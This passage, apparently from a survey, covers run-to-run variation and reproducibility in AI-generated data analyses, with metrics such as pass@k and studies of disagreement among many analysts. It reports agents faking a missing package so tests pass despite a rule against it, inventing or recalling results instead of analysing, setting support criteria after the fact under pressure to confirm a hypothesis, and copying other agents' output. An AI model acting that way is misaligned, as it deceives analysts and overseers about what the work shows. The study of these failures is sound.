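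Parallel execution can also change the arithmetic, for the same reason as on a GPU. Buchatskiy, in *Non-deterministic behavior with floating point in parallel mode*, ran the same sum twice in PostgreSQL and got 448157055361.341, then 448157055361.348. Without parallel execution, the total was 448157055361.319 every time. Differences this small rarely matter in a report, but they can change the result of an exact comparison. DuckDB's documentation gives an example of a standard deviation that should be zero but sometimes comes out as a tiny positive number. A script that drops columns whose standard deviation equals zero could then keep a column in one run and drop it in the next. Running the query on one thread avoids this but is slower.

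Dependence on the system clock is harder to notice. Two runs a minute apart will usually select the same 30 days of orders, but a run next month will select different ones. The date should be a fixed value in the script, with a comment that explains it. Live web data can cause the same problem. The exchange rates may be identical in two consecutive runs but different the next day, or the site may have removed the page. The script should read a saved copy of the data.

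ThinkR recommends running the whole pipeline eight times and comparing the totals and row counts. Two runs are often too few. In its billing example, seven of ten further runs matched the first result and three matched the second. With those odds, two runs would agree 58% of the time, but eight runs would all agree only about 6% of the time. Comparing the complete sorted output is safer than comparing totals, because two amounts can swap without changing the total. If the results differ, the analyst can look for the step where the variation begins by saving the table halfway through the pipeline, repeating the first half, and continuing to narrow the search.

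### What to save, and the final rerun

An analyst can make a program ready for use elsewhere in five steps:

1. Lock the versions. Once the program works, save the exact version of every installed package, including the indirect ones. In Python, `pip freeze` prints such a list. It is risky to leave this for later, because models often fail to infer the right versions from the code, as *From Discussion to Execution* (2026) found.
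2. Build a container, which packages the operating system files, libraries and program together. Keep the finished container as well as the instructions for building it. The same instructions may download newer system packages next year.
3. Save the input data, including anything from the web, and store a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The script can check the hashes before it starts.
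4. Keep the prompts exactly as the program sent them, the model version and the trace.
5. Start the container on a machine that has never held the project, disconnect it from the network, run the script several times and compare the output with the original results.

Saving the prompt file is not enough for the fourth step. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, examined an archived comparison of models that write reports on chest X-rays. Kozłowski could recompute the statistics from the saved labels, but found that 60 calls to Claude, half labelled prompt A and half prompt B in the file names and logs, had all used a third prompt, C. The program had loaded C at the start, and a later line meant to replace it had no effect. Nobody had saved the requests themselves, so Kozłowski had to work this out from the code. A hash of each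 prompt as sent would have immediately shown that the two conditions were the same.

Version numbers need the same care. *TraceCompiler* (2026) reports that its instructions were frozen before the experiments, but also that the frozen text had no version number or log, so readers cannot verify that it stayed the same.

The fifth step requires running the program in full. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a test in which 90% of projects passed a check that looked for missing packages without running the code, but only 38% passed when the check imported the packages.

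Letting an agent repair the environment unsupervised is also risky. Matter gave agents projects that required a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. One agent, SetupX, wrote a substitute for the package in all 16 runs, and the tests passed. This still happened in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added a rule against it to the prompt. A simpler agent that had both the rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem did not fake the package in any of its 16 runs, which covered two models.

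A substitute for a statistics package could return plausible but wrong numbers. An analyst who lets an agent fix the environment should therefore read every change it made and compare the new results with the originals, even if all the tests pass.

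## Measuring variation and choosing the number of runs

A saved script comes from only one run of the model, so measuring variation means giving the model the same task several times. Researchers mostly do this on benchmarks, where a grader marks each run as a success or a failure, so the usual measures are based on the number of successes. Without an answer key, an analyst can still compare what the programs return or what the agents do.

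### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents work on the same 100 tasks and both solve 70% on average. Agent A solves the same 70 tasks on every run, while Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any run.

Let $p$ be an agent's chance of success on one task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent, then

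$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average of its tasks' values. For Agent A, pass^5 is 0.70, because 70 tasks have a value of 1 and 30 have a value of 0. For Agent B, it is $0.7^5$, or 0.168.

Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Agent A's outcome consistency is therefore 1, and Agent B's is $(0.4)^2 = 0.16$.

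The difference between the agents also appears in the variance of their results. If we score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the total variance has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\text{variance of } p}_{\text{between tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{within tasks}}$$

The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both agents. All of Agent A's variance is between tasks, because some tasks are easy and others impossible, while all of Agent B's is within tasks and comes from chance.

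| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Share of variance between tasks | 100% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of one run's score | 0 | 4.6 points |

Agent B is the better choice if a test can identify a correct answer, because five tries will almost always include one. Without such a test, Agent A is easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

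### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

In practice nobody knows $p$. The analyst runs each task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes, and estimates

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator of each fraction is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs. Five runs with three successes give ten possible pairs. Three of these pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. One contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

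Squaring the observed success rate gives an estimate of pass^2 that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Here, that method would give $(3/5)^2 = 0.36$. The curve $p^k$ bends upwards, so overestimating $p$ raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

A second shortcut can be much less accurate. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 cases, made up of 16 Java scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user. The table shows how often the agent's work passed the automatic checks.

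| Runs passed, out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Average success is 72.5%. Pass@5, the share of cases that passed at least once in five runs, is 97% (31 cases), and pass^5, the share that passed every time, is 47% (15 cases). Pass^5 has to be calculated for each case before averaging. Raising the average success rate to the fifth power ($0.725^5$) gives 20%, which is too low because it treats every case as equally hard.

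Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also found in *Beyond pass@1* that pass^k differs from $p^k$, which they interpret as evidence that runs are not independent. Dependence between runs may explain the gap, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of gap even when runs are independent.

The GLM-5.1 results also show that a stable average can hide variation in individual cases. The benchmark's overall score, which combines the automatic checks with five ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 over the five runs, yet half of the cases passed on some runs and failed on others. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had each of three models write three separate sets of C++ programs. The share of programs with memory or arithmetic faults at run time was similarly stable, varying by at most 1.8 percentage points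 within each model. A stable rate like this is enough to support a claim about a model, but it gives little help in judging whether a particular program is faulty.

### Agreement between programs

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, made the first systematic study of how much generated code varies. They sent each of 829 programming problems to GPT-3.5 five times, ran the five programs on the same tests and compared the outputs:

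$$\text{output agreement} = \frac{\text{tests on which all the programs return the same output}}{\text{all tests}}$$

The measure needs test inputs but no correct answers. The table gives the share of problems for which there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output.

| Problem collection | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 51.0% | 27.4% |
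| HumanEval | 47.6% | 18.3% |

At temperature 1, the model produced one program that passed every test and another that passed none for 40% of the HumanEval problems. On CodeContests, lowering the temperature to zero raised the average agreement between programs from 0.09 to 0.37, but the share of tests they passed stayed at about 0.16.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these percentages would probably be much lower for a current one, because correct programs give the same output on most such tests and agreement therefore rises with accuracy. The method is still useful. An analyst can run several generated programs on one small table containing missing values, duplicates and ties, and see where the outputs differ.

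Agreement among all the programs can fall but not rise as more programs are compared. On HumanEval, it averaged 0.39 for all five programs and 0.67 for pairs. The average over pairs is therefore better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

### Agreement between actions

For agents, researchers also compare the steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* defines the similarity of two tool sequences as

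$$1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

and averages it over all pairs of runs. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If one run calls load, clean, fit and plot, and another calls load, fit and plot, the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.75.

A separate measure compares the arguments, which are the values that the agent passes to each tool. It is the number of argument settings that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct settings across both. If both calls request the sales table, one for 2024 and the other for 2025, they share one of three distinct settings, which gives 0.33.

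Six models did 19 office tasks with simulated tools, ten times each at temperature 1. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Where tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was lower. Argument consistency had no detectable relationship with correctness, perhaps because many differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization.

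That last finding is a poor guide to data analysis. An analysis agent may do nearly everything through one tool that runs Python, with the whole program passed as the argument. Two runs could then have identical tool sequences and still treat missing values differently, so it makes more sense to compare what their programs return.

Vague requests make agents less consistent. In the same study, argument consistency was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer instructions help agents that operate desktop software. They rewrote each task to state what would count as success. pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Some of the gain is higher accuracy rather than greater consistency, because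 the rewritten tasks drew on the grader's criteria. An analyst who knows which records to exclude can get the same benefit by specifying them in the prompt.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models by running them at temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic. This raised pass^3 for two of them and lowered it for the third, from 22% to 17%. All three still had a lower pass^3 than pass^1, so the agents did not repeat all their successes.

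### How much coding agents vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated runs. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which tests check the agent's repair. They combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 records.

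Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. A developer who tests a new version once and sees a two-point gain may therefore be seeing only chance variation.

On individual tasks the agents varied far more. The table shows two of the configurations.

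| Model and agent program | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Even at temperature zero, a small difference between two runs can decide whether the model solves the task. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One run continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

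These models are well behind the current leaders, but newer ones vary too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, five times each, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Runs of the same task fell into more than one of these bands on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also analysed public leaderboard runs on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer terminal. There, 27 to 42% of tasks had both passes and failures in five runs. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest models in the study, passed 43 tasks on the first run but failed 21 of them at least once in the other four.

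People tend to save the run that worked, which creates a bias. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam, the unstable ones scored lower on average than they had originally. This is partly inevitable, because a rerun can't beat a top score. Still, anyone who tries an agent until it succeeds and then relies on it should expect the next run to do worse.

### Splitting the variance

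To split the variance in real data, let $\hat p$ be a task's observed success rate over $n$ runs. The two parts are estimated by

$$W = \text{average of } \tfrac{n}{n-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p) \qquad\qquad B = (\text{sample variance of } \hat p) - \tfrac{W}{n}$$

where $W$ is the variance within tasks and $B$ the variance between them. The formula for $B$ subtracts $W/n$ because chance alone makes observed success rates differ, even among equally hard tasks.

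Sediqin and colleagues similarly split the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, or 78% and 22% of the total. A minority of tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 over its five runs, compared with about 0.35 for the tasks that changed band. Of the 24 tasks that Sonnet passed at least once, it passed only 12 in every run.

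For the 32 Java cases above, the formulas give $W$ = 0.128 and $B$ = 0.074, so only 37% of the variance lies between tasks. This share depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Almost any agent will look consistent from run to run on a benchmark full of tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

Estimates of instability can vary widely between rounds of testing. Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet twice with the same configuration. In one round, 25% of 87 tasks changed band. In the other, which used 50 of those 87 tasks, 46% did. A random draw of 50 should have included about 13 unstable tasks, but 23 changed band. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, and the paper does not identify another cause.

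### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted five times all 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. The overall reliability score combined consistency, robustness to faults and rephrased prompts, and how well the agent's stated confidence matched its results.

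Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, while reliability barely improved on GAIA and improved moderately on τ-bench. Outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of this pattern may arise because outcome consistency treats reliable failure and reliable success alike. If a model's average success is $a$, its outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.36 for a model that solves 20% of tasks, 0 for one that solves 50% and 0.81 for one that solves 95%. A weak model that starts to solve hard tasks occasionally can therefore become more useful but less consistent. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

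I would not dismiss the finding on these grounds, since even newer models showed plenty of inconsistency on Terminal-Bench. However, variation does not rise or fall steadily from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam, where 38% of tasks were unstable for Opus 5.5 and 22% for Opus 5.

### How many runs to make

The answer depends on what the runs are for. To compare two systems on a fixed set of tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard power calculation:

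$$n \;\ge\; 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs for each system, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to detect. For the usual 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, the result is

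$$2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.5}{2}\right)^2 = 8.8$$

or nine runs per system. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest run counts in the table are too low because the formula assumes that the standard deviation is already known, and one or two runs are not enough to estimate it well.

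The standard deviations come from a benchmark with 500 tasks, and a smaller benchmark gives noisier scores. With 50 similar tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would rise to about 4.7, and detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 90 runs per system. The total number of attempts would stay about the same, at roughly 4,500 per system.

Both systems usually face the same tasks, so the analyst can also compare them task by task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a task reliably solved if every run succeeds. They then count the tasks that become reliable under the new setting ($b$) and those that stop being reliable ($c$), and calculate McNemar's statistic:

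$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If a new prompt makes 18 tasks reliable and 6 unreliable, McNemar's statistic is (18 − 6)²/(18 + 6) = 6, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task, is also used because McNemar's test ignores a change from one success in three runs to two.

### More runs or more tasks

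Extra runs give a better estimate for the tasks in the benchmark. Someone who wants to know how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind also has to allow for the choice of tasks. For $T$ independently chosen tasks with $n$ runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\text{variance between tasks} + \frac{\text{variance within tasks}}{n}\right)$$

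More runs per task shrink only the second term. In the paper's simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each task, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

With Sonnet's variances of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, going from one run per task to five would reduce the standard error by only 9%. Testing 28% more tasks once each would reduce it as much as testing the original tasks an unlimited number of times. Repeated runs are still necessary to find out which tasks are unstable.

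### Repeating a single analysis

Many analysts have just one task. If all $n$ runs succeed, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. This lower bound is only 55% for five runs and 74% for ten. Raising it to 95% takes 59 runs, all successful.

Similar arithmetic applies when nobody can grade the runs. Suppose the model handles duplicates differently in one run out of ten. Five runs will miss this variant 59% of the time, and ten runs 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs are enough to expose serious instability, but agreement among them is only weak evidence of stability.

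### Why few runs exaggerate consistency

With only one run, every task looks perfectly consistent, because its observed success rate is either 0 or 1. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. If the true outcome consistency is $C$, the formula that Rabanser and colleagues use will on average give

$$C + \frac{1-C}{n}$$

For Agent B, whose true value is 0.16, this comes to 0.58 with two runs, 0.33 with five and 0.24 with ten. It is easy to correct. If $\hat C$ is the value calculated from the data, then

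$$\hat C_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{n\hat C - 1}{n-1}$$

is right on average. For the 32 Java cases, the correction lowers outcome consistency from 0.59 to 0.49. Rabanser and colleagues made five runs for every model, so the bias shouldn't change the expected ranking. It does make all the models look more consistent than they are, and shrinks the gaps between them by a fifth.

Counting the tasks on which all runs agree has the same weakness. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task, the chance that all runs agree is 73% for three runs, 59% for five and 35% for ten. More runs could only have raised the share of tasks that Sediqin and colleagues found unstable in five runs.

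The estimators for pass@k and pass^k avoid this bias, as do averages over pairs of runs, but they are all still noisy when there are few runs. Making more runs than k also helps. With exactly five runs, a task's estimated pass^5 can only be 0 or 1, so one unlucky failure lowers the estimate as much as five would.

### Which measure to use

pass@k suits work in which something can reliably pick out the correct run, such as code with a thorough set of tests. The value of k should be the number of attempts the user can afford. For most data analysis there is no such test, and a high pass@5 is little comfort to someone who has five different answers and no way to choose between them.

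pass^k suits a job that has to work every time. An agent that produces a daily report with a 95% chance of success has a 77% chance of getting through five days without a failure, and a 36% chance of getting through 20. Here k should be the number of runs between one human check and the next.

The choice of metric can change which model looks better. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. The training clearly raised average success, but pass@5 was not significantly different and pass@20 was almost the same. The new version is therefore better for a user who makes one attempt, but offers hardly any advantage to a user who can make 20 attempts and recognise the right one.

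| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Choose between two models or prompts | Average success over repeated runs, compared task by task |
| Retry until a test passes | pass@k |
| Let an agent work unattended | pass^k |
| See whether another request would give an equivalent program | Output agreement, averaged over pairs |
| Audit whether an agent follows the same procedure | Similarity of tool sequences |
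| Divide a budget between tasks and runs | Variance between and within tasks |

It is best to report outcome consistency alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. When an analysis produces a number, such as a regression slope, the analyst has to either decide how close to the reference value counts as a success or measure the dispersion (how far apart the estimates from repeated runs are).

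## How far repeated analyses of the same data disagree

Expert analysts often disagree about the same data, and their disagreement provides a benchmark for how much a model's results vary between runs. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known case, a project published in 2018 in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams one football dataset and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than light-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning they had nearly three times the odds.

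Later projects found the same in other fields. Seventy-three teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The choices that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation. In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses on the same trading data. The spread of their estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis, as Gao and Xiao (2026) note in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. Menkveld and colleagues, who ran the project, call this variation between teams the nonstandard error, as distinct from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary between samples of data.

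The finance project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao ran a similar experiment with 150 agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. At that cost, many more people can measure or exploit this kind of disagreement.

### Chance, forks and mistakes

When a model's runs disagree about the same data, there are three possible sources:

- Chance. Random sampling or a rounding difference changes which token the model picks.
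- Defensible forks. One run measures trading volume in dollars and another in shares, and a competent analyst could defend either.
- Mistakes. One run leaves out an input file, or reports a number that its code never produced.

The causes of disagreement overlap, because chance often decides which option a run takes or whether it makes a mistake. But models can also disagree without chance. If one model always chooses dollars and another always chooses shares, they will disagree every time, and rerunning either one alone will not reveal the disagreement.

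### How small choices move a regression slope

In the New Brunswick task described earlier, Cui and Alexander's regression slopes fell into clusters, which suggests that the programs used a limited number of different approaches. These approaches differed mostly in data preparation. Agreement with the human analyst was lowest in the steps that identify reappointments and count them by organisation and year.

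The following invented figures show how this can happen. The regression asks how the reappointment rate changes with the number of appointments.

| Organisation, 2020 | Appointments | Reappointments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Education | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| None recorded | 4 | 2 | 50% |

If a program drops the records that have no organisation, two points remain, and the rate rises by 5 percentage points over 10 appointments, a slope of +0.5. If the program keeps those records as a third group, the slope becomes −1.35. When grouping, pandas, the usual Python library for such work, drops records with a missing group name by default, so a model can make this choice without mentioning it. Only 1.5% of the real records lacked an organisation.

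Sorting matters because a program treats the first record of a person in a post as the appointment and later ones as reappointments. If a program sorts only by name, the order of each person's records depends on how it read the files. If a 2020 record comes before the same person's 2018 record, the program counts the reappointment in 2018. Health's rate for 2020 falls to 10%, and the slope between Health and Education triples to +1.5.

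How names are matched can also change the slope. Names in the real data are inconsistent, so if "John Smith" and "Jon Smith" are the same person, a program that requires an exact match will miss the reappointment. Finding one more reappointment in Health would raise its rate to 30% and change the slope to −0.5.

The real data cover about 17 organisations in each of 12 years, so a single record matters far less there than in this example. But a rule about missing values or sorting applies to every record.

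Another problem is that the original data already mark 23.5% of records as reappointments. Someone first appointed in 2010 and reappointed in 2014 appears only once in data that begin in 2013. According to Cui and Alexander's summary, the prompt instructed the model to mark repeat appearances as reappointments, but they don't mention any instruction for first appearances that already had the mark. A program that rebuilt the column from scratch would lose this person's reappointment. This may partly explain why the models' rates were nearly always lower than the human analyst's when the two differed, although Cui and Alexander don't test it.

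Some of these differences are defensible choices, such as whether to keep records that have no organisation. But some programs made mistakes, leaving out input files or misreading the years. Differences in sorting are harder to classify, though the prompt listed the columns to sort by, in order, so a program that ignored them did not follow its instructions.

The few runs that might have led an analyst to report a significant relationship all came from prompts to write the whole analysis as one program. All the models wrote their code without seeing its output, so they could not spot a strange table and correct it.

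### Disagreement among runs that pass an audit

Bertran and colleagues used agents that could run their code, look at the results and revise. They collected 4,946 runs with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The agents worked on three datasets:

- the football data;
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to finish a task;
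- US election surveys, used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset. For the football dataset, this was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, adjusted for other factors. Fixing the quantity rules out one common cause of apparent disagreement, which is that analysts are answering different questions. The agents still chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which model to fit.

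They also varied the persona, the attitude the prompt told the agent to adopt. Of the five personas, one was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one expected it to be true. The fourth had to search for the most favourable defensible analysis. The fifth had the same task, but the instruction to maximise the evidence was stronger and ended with "I DONT CARE HOW".

A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including its code and output, to screen out mistakes. It checked, among other things, whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and whether the reported numbers came from the code. In trials before the main experiment, some agents had invented all their results, and others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 runs (67%). The table shows the share it excluded.

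| Model | Neutral persona | Strongest instruction to find support | All five personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest exclusion rate, and it may have judged analyses like its own more leniently. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent got the direction of the hypothesis wrong, for example by reporting support when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors, so the researchers corrected them with a simple rule that compared signs.

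Considerable dispersion remained among the approved runs. In the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. They differed in the number of variables they adjusted for, the type of regression, the calculation of standard errors and the way they combined survey years. If the auditor did its job, most of this dispersion comes from defensible forks, with chance helping to decide which option each run took. (All the agents ran at temperature 1.)

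Balaji and colleagues looked more closely at 204 of the football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 from the original human teams. They extracted each decision from the code and grouped them into forks. Seventeen forks were both common, reached by at least a quarter of the analyses, and contested, with those analyses divided substantially between the options. The method of calculating standard errors had the most influence on whether an AI analysis reported support. Other influential choices included how to treat players with no skin-tone rating and those rated in the middle of the scale.

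The 17 forks predicted 26% of the variation in the AI analyses' verdicts, but only 3% of the variation in their odds ratios. Most of the variation in odds ratios must therefore come from rarer choices, combinations of choices or mistakes. Readers of a report could not see all of these, because 7 to 9% of the decisions appeared only in the code.

### Changing the persona

Runs supported the hypothesis more often under the persona with the strongest instruction to find support than under the sceptical persona. Bertran and colleagues report a gap of 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 points for the programming trial. The auditor removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Results differed only modestly between a persona that simply doubted the hypothesis and one that expected it to be true, so most of the gap came from telling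 the agent to search for a result.

Later experiments give mixed results on whether a stated belief is enough to shift an agent's findings. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the data from the 73-team project and opposing beliefs about immigration, but did not ask for any particular result. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

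Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used data from the same project and also told agents to hold anti-immigration views. The agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, made different choices but reached almost the same average estimate as before.

Differences in experimental design probably explain much of this, though the models also differed. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 specifications (complete sets of analysis choices) over ten rounds and then choose one to report. The groups barely differed in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, so selecting one at the end could not affect the average.

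A direct instruction had a much larger effect on the conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported it rose from 2 of 20 to 18. The estimates hardly changed, but the agent often left out the rule it would otherwise have set for deciding what counted as support. One run introduced a rule after the fact and declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. Codex went from 3 supporting runs to 5, a difference that chance could easily explain.

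Independent review does not settle which of these analyses are sound, and the difference between a defensible choice and a mistake is partly a matter of opinion. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses by Miao and colleagues' agents. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts approved 31. But the experts often disagreed, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also saw only a summary of each analysis, so they could object to a bad method but could not have found a bug in the code.

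### When a single fork explains nearly everything

In some analyses, one choice accounts for almost all the disagreement. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The agents estimated the yearly trend in six aspects of market quality. The researchers had to isolate the agents from one another because some had found and copied others' output in trial runs.

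The table gives the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) and the fork that explains the most variance.

| Trend in | Interquartile range (percentage points a year) | Most influential fork | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | type of measure | 62% |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% |
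| Market efficiency | 2.43 | absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | logarithm or raw level | 21% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | logarithm or raw level | 88% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares typically found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade. Sixty of the 150 agents chose shares, so the interquartile range across all agents, about 10.7 percentage points, is the distance between the two groups. Within each group, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points, so an average over all 150 agents would describe neither group.

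Other forks are harder to spot, such as whether to keep the sign of a measure or take its absolute value. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows whether one return helps to predict the next and should be close to zero in an efficient market. If autocorrelation goes from −0.10 to −0.12, its signed value falls but its absolute value rises. The median trend was +1.6% a year among agents that used absolute values and −0.6% among those that kept the sign.

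The 95% figure is the highest of the six. For realized spread, the most influential fork explained only 14% of the variance. A low percentage can also understate a fork's effect. For volatility, separating the agents by their use of logarithms reduced the interquartile range from 0.54 to 0.12 points or less, although this fork explained only 21% of the variance. A few extreme estimates probably account for most of the remaining variance.

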